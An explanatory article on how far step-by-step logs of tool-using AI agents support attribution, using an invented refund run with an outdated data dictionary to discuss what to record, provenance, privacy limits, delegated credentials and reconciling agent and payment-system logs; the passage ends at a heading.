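# How far step-by-step logs of tool-using AI agents support attribution of their actions

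## What an agent's log contains and what it is asked to prove

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through other software. It reads a task, writes some text, sends a request to a database or payment system, reads the response and continues until it has finished. Companies use agents to update customer records, cancel bookings and move money. The software around an agent can store a log of each run, which records in order the text the model wrote, the requests it sent and the responses it received.

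When a run ends badly, an investigator uses the log for attribution. Attribution can mean tracing an action or a failure to a step of the run, a piece of text the agent read, a component of the system, or a person or company accountable for it. A log can be good evidence for one kind of attribution and nearly useless for another.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. If the model produces a tool call, the program executes it and appends the output, called the tool return, to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and produces its next output. A single user request can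 lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model gives its final answer.

Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the model read at the start is still in the prompt at the end. If the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. The closing message means only that the loop has stopped. Bolin describes the work at that point as complete from the agent's perspective, but others may not consider it complete.

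The practice of mixing reasoning with tool calls goes back to *ReAct* (2022) by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. Until then researchers had mostly studied the two abilities apart. Models either reasoned in text without consulting anything, or picked actions with little verbal reasoning. Yao and colleagues start from an agent that at time $t$ has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

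the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far, and that chooses its next action by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. They then enlarge the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action drawn from $L$ is a "thought". It does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation. Its one effect is to lengthen the context, so that $c_{t+1}$ is $c_t$ with the thought added. A thought in an agent's log therefore never moved any money, but it was part of what the model read before it sent the order that did.

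Yao and colleagues also claimed that people can inspect these traces to understand the "decision basis" of an action. They took 100 ReAct runs on a set of multi-step trivia questions, half with correct answers and half without, and labelled them by hand. Of the correct runs, 94% rested on sound reasoning and true facts. Of the failures, they put 47% down to reasoning errors and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. So a reader can sort runs into sensible categories, but the exercise did not test whether the thoughts actually produced the actions, a property known as faithfulness. The model was PaLM-540B, from 2022, which followed a handful of human-written examples. Logs from newer systems may not include the full reasoning in readable form. The sample log entries that Bolin prints contain a short summary of it and an encrypted block.

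For the anatomy of a single step, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, give a convenient notation. A step is

$$s_t = (th_t, a_t, i_t, o_t),$$

where $th_t$ is the thought, $a_t$ the action (the choice of a tool), $i_t$ the input to that tool and $o_t$ the observation, meaning the tool return. A run is the ordered sequence of its steps, and the last one holds the final answer. Kim and colleagues then split the step. The action, input and observation go into what they call an evidence bank, and the thought stays out, because they want to check thoughts against the evidence. For an investigator the split is a sensible habit. The database and the payment system may have their own records of the calls they received, while nothing outside the model can confirm a thought.

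### An invented refund run

In this invented example, a retailer tells its agent to refund every customer whose order arrived more than 10 days late. The agent has access to the order database, a data dictionary (a document that explains what each database column means) and a refund system. Its log looks like this.

| Step | Thought | Action and input | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to know how the database stores lateness. | Read the data dictionary entry for "delay" | "delay: lateness of the order, in days" |
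| 2 | The rule is more than 10 days, so I select delay above 10. | Query the orders with delay > 10 | 412 rows |
| 3 | These 412 orders qualify for a refund. | Send 412 refund orders | 412 refunds paid, 40 euros on average |
| 4 | The task is complete. | None; message to the retailer | "I refunded all 412 customers whose orders came more than 10 days late." |

The dictionary is out of date. The "delay" column holds hours, so ten days is 240. A query for delay above 240 would have returned 37 orders, all of them among the 412. Every customer with a claim therefore got a refund, but so did 375 customers without one. At an average of 40 euros per refund, the mistake cost the retailer 15,000 euros.

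Nothing in the table looks like a failure. The query ran, the refund system accepted every order, and the closing message matches the instruction almost word for word. This is a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal. The check that Kim and colleagues propose, which targets models that make things up, would not catch it either. They count a thought as a hallucination if evidence from earlier steps does not support it, but the invented agent's thought in step 2 follows from the dictionary entry in step 1.

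### Four questions about one run

An investigator of the refund run wants to know what happened, where it went wrong, what led the agent to act as it did, and who is responsible for the loss. These questions need different evidence, so a firm answer to one can leave the next unanswered, and even a close reading of the log may not settle them all.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about audits. An auditor has to establish what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper argues that each of these can fail while the others hold. Even a log that looks complete can fail to show what happened. In one of the paper's scenarios, the log records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. A similar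 log of the invented run would show that a query was made and that 412 refunds followed, but it would omit the crucial number, 10.

The log in the table does include the number, so it shows what the agent did, but not whether the agent did anything wrong. Judged by the log alone, the run complies with the retailer's rule, because every refunded order has a delay above 10 and the dictionary gives the unit as days. The investigator needs evidence from outside the log, such as the delivery dates of a few refunded orders, to find out that the run failed.

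Suppose the investigator has that. Where did the run go wrong? Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that the question is ambiguous even when all the causes are known. Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieves a value, and a later step executes a tool call that follows the retrieved value nine times in ten. The outcome depends in equal parts on the two, and the remaining two steps have no effect on anything. Mahale then applied two rules for picking the responsible step to 60 simulated runs:

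- A point-of-commitment rule picks the latest step at which drawing the action afresh still measurably shifts the outcome. It named the executing call in all 60 runs.
- A second rule redraws one step's action, holds the random draws of every later step fixed, and picks the step with the largest effect. It named the retrieval in 52 runs.

Mahale regards both answers as defensible. One rule identifies the point where the outcome became inevitable, and the other identifies the step whose own action made the difference, so anyone reporting an attribution has to say which they were looking for. The chain is a toy example and doesn't show how often the rules disagree in deployed systems. But if they disagree in a structure this simple, there is little reason to expect them to agree in a run of several hundred steps.

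The invented run is similar. The payment order in step 3 is a fair candidate for the point of commitment, because until then the agent could still have looked at the 412 rows, questioned the number and stopped. But the query in step 2 determined what was paid, since step 3 paid whatever the query returned. There is also a case for step 1, where the false unit entered the run, although looking up the column before using it was exactly what a careful analyst would do.

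Identifying step 2 still does not explain why the agent wrote that filter. A model that assumed days without using the dictionary would have produced the same query and the same 412 rows. Explaining the filter requires finding its source, and the answer again depends on the question asked. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's request. The paper therefore makes the auditor's question part of the task. Given the history, the action and the question, a system must name the source and then the steps that carried it forward. The source is the place where the relevant basis for the action first took effect.

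Asking why the agent ordered any refunds in step 3 leads back to the retailer's instruction, while asking why it chose these 412 customers leads through the filter to the dictionary entry. Both answers are right, but only the second helps prevent a repeat. Finding such sources automatically is hard. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 1,396 questions like these, their best system picked the correct source for 64.5% of held-out questions, compared with 60.4% for the strongest frontier model they tested. A correct answer identifies the basis for the action in the visible history, which they distinguish from the causes inside the model's computation.

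The table is even less help in deciding who is responsible for the loss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Its chain for agents has system factors (training, standing instructions and the program around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, and information that may be false or misleading) and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or executes. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm but result from the other factors.

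In the refund run, the outdated entry and a refund system that lets an agent pay 412 customers without anyone's approval are both contextual factors. Standing instructions that never told the agent when to ask for approval would be a system factor, and the agent's failure to question the number 412 might count as a cognitive error. The log contains the false entry, but not the name of the person who should have updated the dictionary or the reason nobody set a limit on refunds. This is why Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have system documentation and information about the tools as well as activity logs. Which of the people involved is liable is a legal question that reconstructing the run can't settle.

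### Influence and justification

The dictionary entry led to the wrong refunds but did not justify them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, separates these two facts by using a different test for each kind of link between a text and an action.

Use is the weakest link between a text and a step. It means only that the program supplied the text to the step, which a log can record directly. Dependence is stronger, because it requires that the step would have gone differently had the text been absent or different. An agent may receive ten documents and depend on one of them. Reading a log cannot establish dependence. That usually takes a replay, in which the investigator runs the agent again from a logged point with the text removed or altered. The order of the steps does not establish dependence either. The agent's stated reasons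 are, in the survey's terms, merely "declared", because a model can cite a passage it did not rely on or act on one it never mentions.

A text supports a decision when a third party who read only the two would judge that the text warrants the decision, even if no agent ever saw the text. Support is therefore separate from influence. A tool return can change a decision without supporting it, and a document that had no influence on a decision may still support it.

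Suppose that, in the invented run, a replay with the entry corrected to hours makes the agent filter for delay above 240 and refund 37 customers. Then the entry influenced the action. The entry also supports the original filter of 10 under the definition Wang and colleagues use, which takes the content of a text as given, because the entry would warrant that filter if "delay" really were in days. Once the investigator learns the true unit, however, that finding contradicts the entry and invalidates the claim the agent based on it. The record then shows both that the entry influenced the action and that it was false.

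Philosophers have a stricter notion of justification, which suits the refund case better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons in light of which someone acts, and reasons that explain the action. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing. Most philosophers hold that only facts can favour an action, and on that view nothing favours the killing, because Desdemona was faithful. Similarly, the entry explains the 375 wrong refunds, but no fact about those orders favoured paying them. This parallel does not require a language model to have beliefs as Othello does.

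Some philosophers deny that only facts count as reasons. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses Bernard Williams's case of a man who orders a gin and tonic and gets petrol that looks just like it. Perspectivists say that he has a reason to drink it, given what he reasonably believes. By that standard, the agent had a reason to refund all 412 customers. Their opponents reply with J. L. Austin's distinction between justifying an act, which means showing that it was right, and excusing it, which means admitting that it was wrong but citing ignorance or mistake. The perspectivist verdict is of little use to the retailer, which has lost 15,000 euros either way. The outdated entry may partly excuse the refunds, and how far it does depends in part on what else the agent had in its context. The excuse would be a poor one if step 2 had also returned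 delivery dates showing that most of the 412 orders arrived within a day or two of the promised date.

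## Choosing what to record at each step

The outdated dictionary is a weaker excuse for the refund agent if the agent had also read the delivery dates. The log in the invented example doesn't show whether it had, because it records the agent's thoughts, calls and results but not the full text the model read at each step. Someone chose what to record before the run began, when nobody knew what would go wrong. A sensible choice starts from the questions an investigator may have to answer.

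### The fields and the questions behind them

Without the exact input to each model call, nobody can establish what information the agent had. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an auditing framework that stores this input in full: the standing instructions, the whole context assembled before each call, the request as sent to the model's provider, and the definition of every tool. Researchers can then read the input directly instead of inferring it from the output. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that takes a similar snapshot just before sending each request, and gives it an identifier computed from its content so that later analyses can refer to the same request. The model's input also includes the tool definitions, which are easy to forget. If the definition of the refund tool in the invented example had required a manager's approval for more than 50 refunds at once,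 the agent's conduct in step 3 would look much worse.

Storing the full input to every model call takes a lot of space, because each prompt in an agent loop repeats the one before it. If a run has 300 steps and each adds one unit of text, storing every prompt whole takes 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 units, although the text itself is only 300 units long. A log can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and listing, for each call, the pieces that made up the prompt. If the program replaces a long prompt with a shorter one, as Codex does, the log must also store the shorter one, because later calls build on it.

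An investigator who doesn't know which model ran cannot say whether a replay tests the same system, or whether an update changed the agent's behaviour. The name in the request is not enough to identify the model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for recording what software does, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. Even the provider's name can be wrong, because several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. For the same reason, the record should include the version of the standing instructions and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Recording these settings doesn't guarantee an identical replay. OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed, a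 number that fixes the random draws, are more likely to return the same result.

The written reasoning shows whether the agent claimed to rely on the dictionary or never mentioned it. Without that text, an investigator has no stated reason to test. But the reasoning is still a self-report, and some providers withhold it, so the other fields have to be enough to support attribution without it.

Those fields include the tool's name, its arguments and the raw return. In the refund case, a log without the arguments would omit the filter of 10. The raw return is needed to tell a wrong result from a correct one that the model misread. *Fail Loudly* (2026) presents a system for data-analysis agents that records each query's text, input tables, result columns, row count and visible rows. The visible rows are worth recording separately from the row count because a program may show the model only the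 top of a long result.

Logs need to record failed calls as carefully as successful ones. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the field for a tool's result covers only successful calls. A failed call gets a short error class such as "timeout", which, for a refund order, doesn't show whether the customer got the money.

Programs often resend failed requests automatically. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that a rejected request followed by a success can look like one fast call if the retry code sits outside the recorded operation. A hidden retry mostly distorts the timing of a model call, but a retried refund could pay a customer twice, and nobody could explain the second payment without an entry for each attempt. In the remedy Jarmak (2026) describes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the program records the planned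 action and an operation number before it sends anything. A retry reuses the number, so the outside system can return the earlier result instead of acting again.

Jarmak also describes cases where the program sends a request and the outside system acts on it, but the result never reaches storage. A log with this gap would end before the refunds. A record therefore also needs to include the resulting state, checked in the payment system itself where possible, so that an investigator knows what changed as well as what the agent requested.

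Approval records show whether anyone allowed the action and what that person had seen when they did. Recording only "approved" or "rejected" is not enough, because in some systems an action can go ahead even after a reviewer rejects it. Jarmak calls such a review advisory, as opposed to a gate that can stop execution. The record should therefore include what happened after the decision. In *AgentEvolver*'s system, an operation blocked by policy still gets its own result, so a reader can tell it from one that ran and failed. Proving that the named approver gave the approval is a separate problem.

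### Step 2 written out

A fuller record of step 2 of the invented run might look like this.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Refund run 317, step 2, 3 March, 10:14:07 |
| Model | Requested: "model-x". Reported: "model-x-0212" |
| Standing instructions | Version 14 |
| Input | Three stored texts: instructions with tool definitions; the retailer's request; step 1 with its return |
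| Written reasoning | "The rule is more than 10 days, so I select delay above 10." |
| Tool and arguments | Order database: `SELECT order_id, customer_id, amount, delay FROM orders WHERE delay > 10 ORDER BY order_id` |
| Raw return | 412 rows, all shown to the model and stored in full; delays from 11 to 610 |
| Data versions | Orders as of 10:14:05; dictionary entry last edited two years earlier |
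| Attempts | One, without errors |
| Resulting state | No change (the query only reads) |
| Approval | None required, none requested |

This record shows that neither the query result nor anything else in the input contained delivery dates. But it also weakens the excuse, because a delay of 610 days would mean that a parcel arrived 20 months late, which a careful reader of the rows should have found odd. A log that kept only "412 rows" would have lost that clue. The age of the dictionary entry also gives the investigator a reason to check whether anyone changed the column in the past two years.

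### Queries on tables that change

If the retailer's staff discover the mistake and convert the "delay" column to days, the logged query will return 37 rows. An investigator who reruns it would find that the agent paid 375 customers whom the query did not select, and might blame the agent for a fault in the data. Correcting the dictionary entry would similarly damage the evidence for step 1.

A log can guard against this in four ways.

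| What the log keeps | What an investigator can do with it | Costs and weak points |
|---|---|---|
| The full result | Read exactly what came back | Takes the most space in the log and copies personal data; omits rows the query did not select |
| A hash, meaning a short fingerprint computed from the result | Check whether a rerun gives the same result | Takes a few dozen bytes; cannot restore lost rows |
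| A snapshot identifier | Query a saved copy of the database | Someone must store the copy; changes made between two snapshots are lost |
| A time-stamped query | Rerun the query on the data as they stood at that time | Takes little space in the log; the database must keep old versions of its rows |

Research archives face the same difficulty when a scientist cites a dataset that later changes. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) recommends that archives keep earlier versions of changed data and record when each change became visible. An archive should also store each query that someone wants to cite, with the time it ran, so that it can rerun the query against the data as it was then. It should return rows in a fixed order and store a checksum, a hash used to detect changes.

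Rauber and Parsons reject exported copies as a substitute for this method because the copies waste space and are hard to manage, though an archive may keep some as a precaution. They also advise against reconstructing old data by undoing a list of changes, since that would halt the archive's normal service. Their method works only for queries that give the same answer on any software. Even an average may not qualify, because its value can depend on the numerical accuracy of the program that computes it.

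Fixing the order of rows matters because the same query can return different results even when the data has not changed. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reran 147 logged read-only calls that an agent had made on an unchanged collection of Slovak web pages. Only 139 results were identical byte for byte. Five contained the same rows in a different order, and three contained partly different rows. Those three queries had asked for a limited number of rows, and because some rows tied at the cutoff, the database could return any of the tied rows. Comparing simple hashes would therefore have wrongly flagged eight results as changed, and sorting the rows before hashing would still have left three wrongly flagged. The researchers fixed the order in their own tool but could not do so for queries the agent wrote itself.

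Archives control their own databases, but a company's agent may query a system that belongs to someone else and keeps no old versions. Storing the full result is then the only reliable choice. If the model read the whole result, a log of complete inputs already contains it in the next prompt, so no separate copy is needed. The 412 rows of the refund run, at perhaps 50 bytes each, would take up about 20 kilobytes. The stored result can't show whether the query missed a customer with a valid claim. To check that, an investigator needs the rest of the table as it stood on 3 March.

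### Forms of record

The simplest log is a flat list of events in the order they happened. It is enough to reconstruct a run, but it doesn't show where a particular value came from. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a web page and later sends an email. The list shows both events, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's reasoning.

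OpenTelemetry's conventions use nested spans, where each span records one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The span for a whole run can contain spans for its model calls and tool calls, so a reader can see which larger operation each call was part of. The format is spreading. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began offering export of these traces from its Claude platform as a public beta in October 2026. But the conventions are not settled. Holloran reported on 4 December 2026 that those for generative AI had their own repository, where all of them still had the status "Development". Field names can still change, so anyone comparing logs from different months needs to know which version of the conventions each log follows.

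The default settings are a bigger problem for an investigator. OpenTelemetry advises software makers to leave out instructions, messages, model outputs, and tool arguments and results unless the user opts in. A default trace of the refund run would show that a database tool ran, how long it took and that it raised no error, but it would not contain the filter, the rows or the dictionary entry. Some systems also keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to measure average speed but may not include the run under investigation.

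Provenance graphs represent where values came from. Their nodes are texts and operations, connected by typed links. Wang and colleagues define nine types of link and distinguish three ways a link can enter the graph: the program can record it during the run, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. In the refund run, the program could record that the lookup in step 1 generated the dictionary entry and that the model call in step 2 used it. It could not record that the filter depended on the entry; someone has to infer that from a replay or a similar test.

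Because even the most detailed log cannot show what each step depended on, Wang and colleagues advise a team with a limited budget to log each step and spend the rest on replay tools and rules for human annotators. The advice is sound as long as the step records include full inputs, because a replay has to start from them. Even with better tools, two careful annotators can draw different dependency graphs of the same run, for instance because they disagree about whether a passage that the agent had but didn't need counts as a dependency. A score against one "correct" graph then measures agreement between annotators as much as the quality of the tracing. Evaluators could instead accept any graph from an agreed set, or score each link separately and give less weight to the contested ones. The survey doesn't choose between these methods.

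Software normally stores its current state and keeps a separate log. With event sourcing, it instead stores a list of events that it can add to but never edit, and computes the current state from that list. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents. The agents cannot write files. They propose changes in a fixed format, and a conventional program checks each proposal, applies it and stores the event. Anyone can then rebuild the project's state from the list and compare hashes to see whether it matches. The paper also calls this rebuilding "replay", but no model runs again, so the procedure does not test why an agent acted.

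dos Santos Filho tried the design on two projects, one with 49 events and one with 86. Both passed the hash check, although the larger project had finished only 31 of its 50 tasks. The extra cost was small: an estimated 200 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per model call, and about 15 kilobytes for the larger log. But that comes to some 175 bytes per event, far too little to hold what the models read. The larger project also cut the number of event types from 15 to 5 and left readers to infer file writes from the sequence. Such a log can prove that the state follows from the recorded events and still leave most questions about the agent open. The method also reaches only as far as the program's control. Recomputing a project's files is easy, but no log can recompute 15,000 euros back into the retailer's account.

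Other designs organise the record around claims. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) lists the records needed to answer each question an auditor would ask. To trace a number in a scientific manuscript, for example, the auditor needs the claim, its place in the text, the source table or run, and the result of a check that compares the claimed value with the source. In the refund run, such a check would pass the "412" in the closing message, since 412 rows came back. The false part of the message, "more than 10 days late", would also pass if the checker trusted the dictionary.

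*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) goes further and allows no lasting change without a record. The name stands for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence. Each record contains a claim, the kind of reasoning it requires, the evidence offered, the tests made, any failures, what is still missing, and a verdict. Chang and Chang compare TRACE to a flight recorder, which makes it possible to analyse an accident but does not fly the aircraft. In their flood rescue example, a predictive model assigns high confidence to a route, but its own reliability scores contradict that confidence. The system holds the plan back, requests a drone observation, adds a corrected claim to the record and approves a different route.

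For the refund run, the record would state the claim that "delay" is in days, give the dictionary entry as evidence, and list no tests. The benefit would depend on the system's standard of evidence rather than the format, since a system could refuse to pay until someone compared a few rows with delivery dates, or accept the entry and pay all 412 customers. Chang and Chang present the rescue as an illustration and leave the evaluation of their design to future work. Storing verdicts instead of raw material is also risky because the verdicts may be wrong. Jarmak's advice on agent memory, which applies here, is to keep an unaltered source record, derive other views from it, and note which version of the method produced each view. Someone can then rebuild a view if its method turns out to be faulty.

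### What the survey of agent traces covered

Many formats are available, and Wang and colleagues looked for an existing system that does the whole job. Their search method affects how far we can rely on their answer. They began with 15 well-known works and followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new that met their criteria. They screened works by title and abstract, then kept those whose full text showed that they recorded, linked, restricted or evaluated the intermediate parts of a run, or laid the foundations for such work. This left 71 works, of which 51 were peer-reviewed, 17 were preprints and 3 were standards or specifications. Twenty-four of the 71 dated from 2026.

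They report three gaps. Few systems combine detailed records with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence and tool returns through memory to actions and recovery. They also found little discussion, across the systems they reviewed, of how to protect logs against later changes.

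The finding about benchmarks is the firmest because it follows from a fixed rule applied to a published table. The finding about systems is less certain because the table behind it lists only each system's main purpose. No independent second coder checked the judgments, and a different set of starting works might have led to different findings. The survey advises more caution about monitoring tools and runtime controls, where many of the preprints fall. It does not prove that no complete system exists, but a company choosing a format today shouldn't expect to find one ready-made, or a ready-made way to measure what a log lacks. According to the survey, "trace completeness" has no agreed definition yet. The ground truth for scoring a log is also hard to obtain by observation, because the missing part was not recorded.

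### The case against recording everything

A full log of the refund run contains the orders and payments of 412 customers, and perhaps the password the agent used to open the database. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, raise this concern about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects to a user's files, browser and messaging apps. Its stored transcripts can keep sensitive information long after the conversation. OpenTelemetry gives similar reasons for leaving content out by default: storage is expensive, regulations may forbid keeping the content, and the engineers who monitor a system often should not see customer data. Holloran adds that the company that hosts the traces probably has looser access controls than the database the data came from.

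These are good reasons not to copy everything into an ordinary monitoring system, but weaker reasons for keeping nothing, because the most useful evidence is often harmless. The filter of 10, the dictionary entry and the column of delays don't identify anyone. Redaction could remove names, addresses and passwords from the refund log and leave the explanation of the error intact. It has to be selective, because a rule that deleted every date as personal data would also delete the delivery dates that could show the error.

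When the sensitive content itself matters, restricting access to it is the better option. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace, so that each can have its own access rules. OpenTelemetry plans to define a common format for these references but has not yet done so. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving investigators only the part of the log they need and recording who inspected which evidence and when. Those records make misuse easier to trace, but the sensitive data still exist, and a break-in could expose them.

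Only deletion removes that risk, which is the argument for retention limits. But if the retailer deletes its logs after 30 days and only notices the missing 15,000 euros in its quarterly accounts, the evidence will be gone. The retailer should therefore keep logs at least as long as errors usually take to surface, and longer where the law requires it. It can also delete in stages, removing customer details early and keeping the queries, versions and checksums. Rauber and Parsons point out that if an archive has to delete data for legal reasons, the result of rerunning a query will no longer match the stored checksum. An investigator will then at least know that the result is not the one the agent received.

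## Showing whose action it was and that the log is intact

Even a detailed log kept by the agent cannot prove that this agent made the payments in the refund run, rather than another program or an employee. It also cannot prove that nobody edited the log afterwards.

### One login for many callers

Companies often connect software to a database through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the invented retailer has one such account, "refunds-app", for its payment system. The refund agent, a second agent that handles damaged goods, and the staff who issue refunds through an internal website all use it. The payment system checks the password and writes "refunds-app" beside every payment, but it can't record which of them made the payment because they all use the same login.

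An investigator could use the order numbers in the agent's log to pick out its 412 payments, but only by assuming that the log is correct about which payments the agent made, which is what is in doubt. If an employee had refunded one of those orders by hand that morning, the payment system's entry would look the same as if the agent had done it.

Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that a proposal from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is based on the premise that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities and stop running them anonymously on shared logins.

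### Naming the agent, the user and the request

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how to show whose action it was, mostly with existing protocols. Each running copy of an agent gets its own identifier. The software that runs the agent generates a private key and keeps it secret. A short-lived credential ties the identifier to that key, and the agent must prove that it holds the key whenever it presents the credential. The design also adds a label marking the caller as an AI agent, so that a payment system can tell it from a program operated by a human.

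Binding a credential to a key matters because attackers steal credentials. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on how organisations can avoid exposing access tokens, the short digital passes that programs use to access each other. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief may have made a payment that appears under the agent's name. A thief who copies a key-bound credential also needs the key to use it, but an attacker who controls the agent's computer could use both.

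Showing whom an agent was working for requires a delegated credential, which identifies both the user and the agent, rather than an identifier for the agent alone. In OAuth, a common protocol for giving one program limited access to another, this credential is a token with an "act" field that can identify the party acting on someone else's behalf. The token also specifies which service it is for, what it permits and when it expires. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent gets a narrower token with its name added to the end of a chain of names. Nobody may remove earlier names from the chain.

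Services need to log the whole chain, because a single name is easy to misread. Kühlewind and Birkholz's text puts the user in the token's main "subject" field, but their sample token puts the agent there. They call the field names placeholders, but a payment system that logged only the subject would record either the user or the agent, depending on which version its engineers had followed.

The last addition is a request number, which the draft calls a trace identifier. The software assigns it when the user makes a request and sends it with every later call. It distinguishes one request from another, since one agent may serve the same user several times in an hour. Each record also includes the event that led to it.

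With all this in place, the payment system's entry for one of the 412 refunds would change as follows.

| Field | With the shared account | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | refunds-app | Refund agent, run 317 |
| Acting for | Not recorded | Head of customer service |
| Permission | Any refund | Refunds of up to 100 euros, until noon on 3 March |
| Request number | None | R-5521 |
| Led to by | Not recorded | Step 3 of the run |
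| Payment | 40 euros | 40 euros |

The investigator can now find the 412 payments by searching for R-5521, without relying on the agent's log. But the 375 wrong refunds have the same caller, user and permission as the 37 right ones. The token permitted refunds, while the instruction permitted them only for orders more than 10 days late, and the payment system had no information about lateness. The entry therefore proves that the agent was technically able to pay, but the investigator still needs the instruction to establish which refunds the retailer wanted. Being named in the token does not make the head of customer service liable for the loss.

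A token limited to 50 refunds per request would have helped more, because the payment system could have stopped the request for 412 refunds until a person approved it. The approver could then sign the approval with their own key. The signature should cover the list of orders and the total of 16,480 euros, because otherwise someone could attach the signed approval to a different request. It would show that the approver's key was used to sign that list, but not that the approver read it.

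### Authority in public descriptions of agents

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) offers evidence on how often descriptions of agents explain who authorised an action. It examined 63 public documents about systems that act with little supervision, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder judged whether certain functions were clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent in each document.

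Thirty-seven documents clearly included records of what the agent did. The limits of the agent's authority were clear in only 17, partly described in 38 and unclear in 8. Only 6 documents clearly placed a check before a consequential action, and only 2 clearly explained how to undo or repair one. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a tool history may show an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. For bookings and refunds, they want the check before the money moves, since an issued refund may be impossible to reverse.

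We can't infer from these counts how many deployed systems lack such controls. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that describe in some detail how agents work, so the sample isn't representative, and no second coder checked the judgments. Researchers writing about a coding agent also have little reason to explain whose permission the agent needs. Shi and DiFranzo accept that this may explain part of the pattern, although the other sources showed a similar tendency.

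The log of the invented run records every refund but doesn't include the name of the person who gave the instruction. One such example is enough to establish the point about tool histories, so the point doesn't depend on the sample.

### Comparing the agent's log with the database's

A database or payment system can keep its own audit log of the commands it carried out. If the administrator has set it up to do so, the log also includes the old and new values of each changed row. Kühlewind and Birkholz want such services to record each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports about it.

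| | Agent's log | Payment system's audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The tool call the model wrote | The command that arrived |
| Purpose | The written reasoning: "These 412 orders qualify for a refund." | None |
| Effect | The tool return: 412 refunds paid | Each payment, with account balances before and after |
| Caller | The agent's own run number | The credential that the caller presented |

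To reconcile them, an investigator first collects every payment with the number R-5521, then searches for payments made with the agent's credential but without that number to find actions outside the recorded run. Next, the investigator pairs each refund order in the agent's log with a payment, using an operation number if the software sent one and the order number otherwise. The investigator then compares amounts and outcomes, allowing for small differences between the two clocks.

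In the invented run, all 412 pairs match. This shows that the agent's orders reached the payment system and that the money left the account. It doesn't show that the refunds were right, since neither log contains a delivery date. The query in step 2 needs a separate check, because an audit log that records only changes will not include a command that just read the table.

A mismatch shows that at least one of the logs is wrong or incomplete, and the kind of mismatch suggests where to look.

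| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The agent's log has a refund that the payment system lacks | The order never arrived; the payment system rejected or reversed it; somebody added the entry later |
| The payment system has a refund that the agent's log lacks | Another program or a thief used the credential; the agent's log lost an entry; somebody deleted one |
| The agent's log has one order and the payment system has two payments | The software resent the request after a timeout |
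| Both have the refund, with different amounts | Software between the two changed the request; somebody edited one of the logs |

Suppose the payment system listed 413 payments under R-5521, with one order number appearing twice. The most likely explanation would be a hidden retry, and the times of the two payments would help confirm it. With the shared account, the investigator would also have to consider every employee who could have paid that customer by hand.

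The more independent the logs are, the stronger the evidence when they agree. A match on the request number proves little, because the payment system copies that number from the agent's call. A match on the amount paid is stronger evidence, because that figure comes from the payment system's own records. If one administrator can edit both logs, even a perfect match is weak evidence. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

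### How a hash chain exposes an edit

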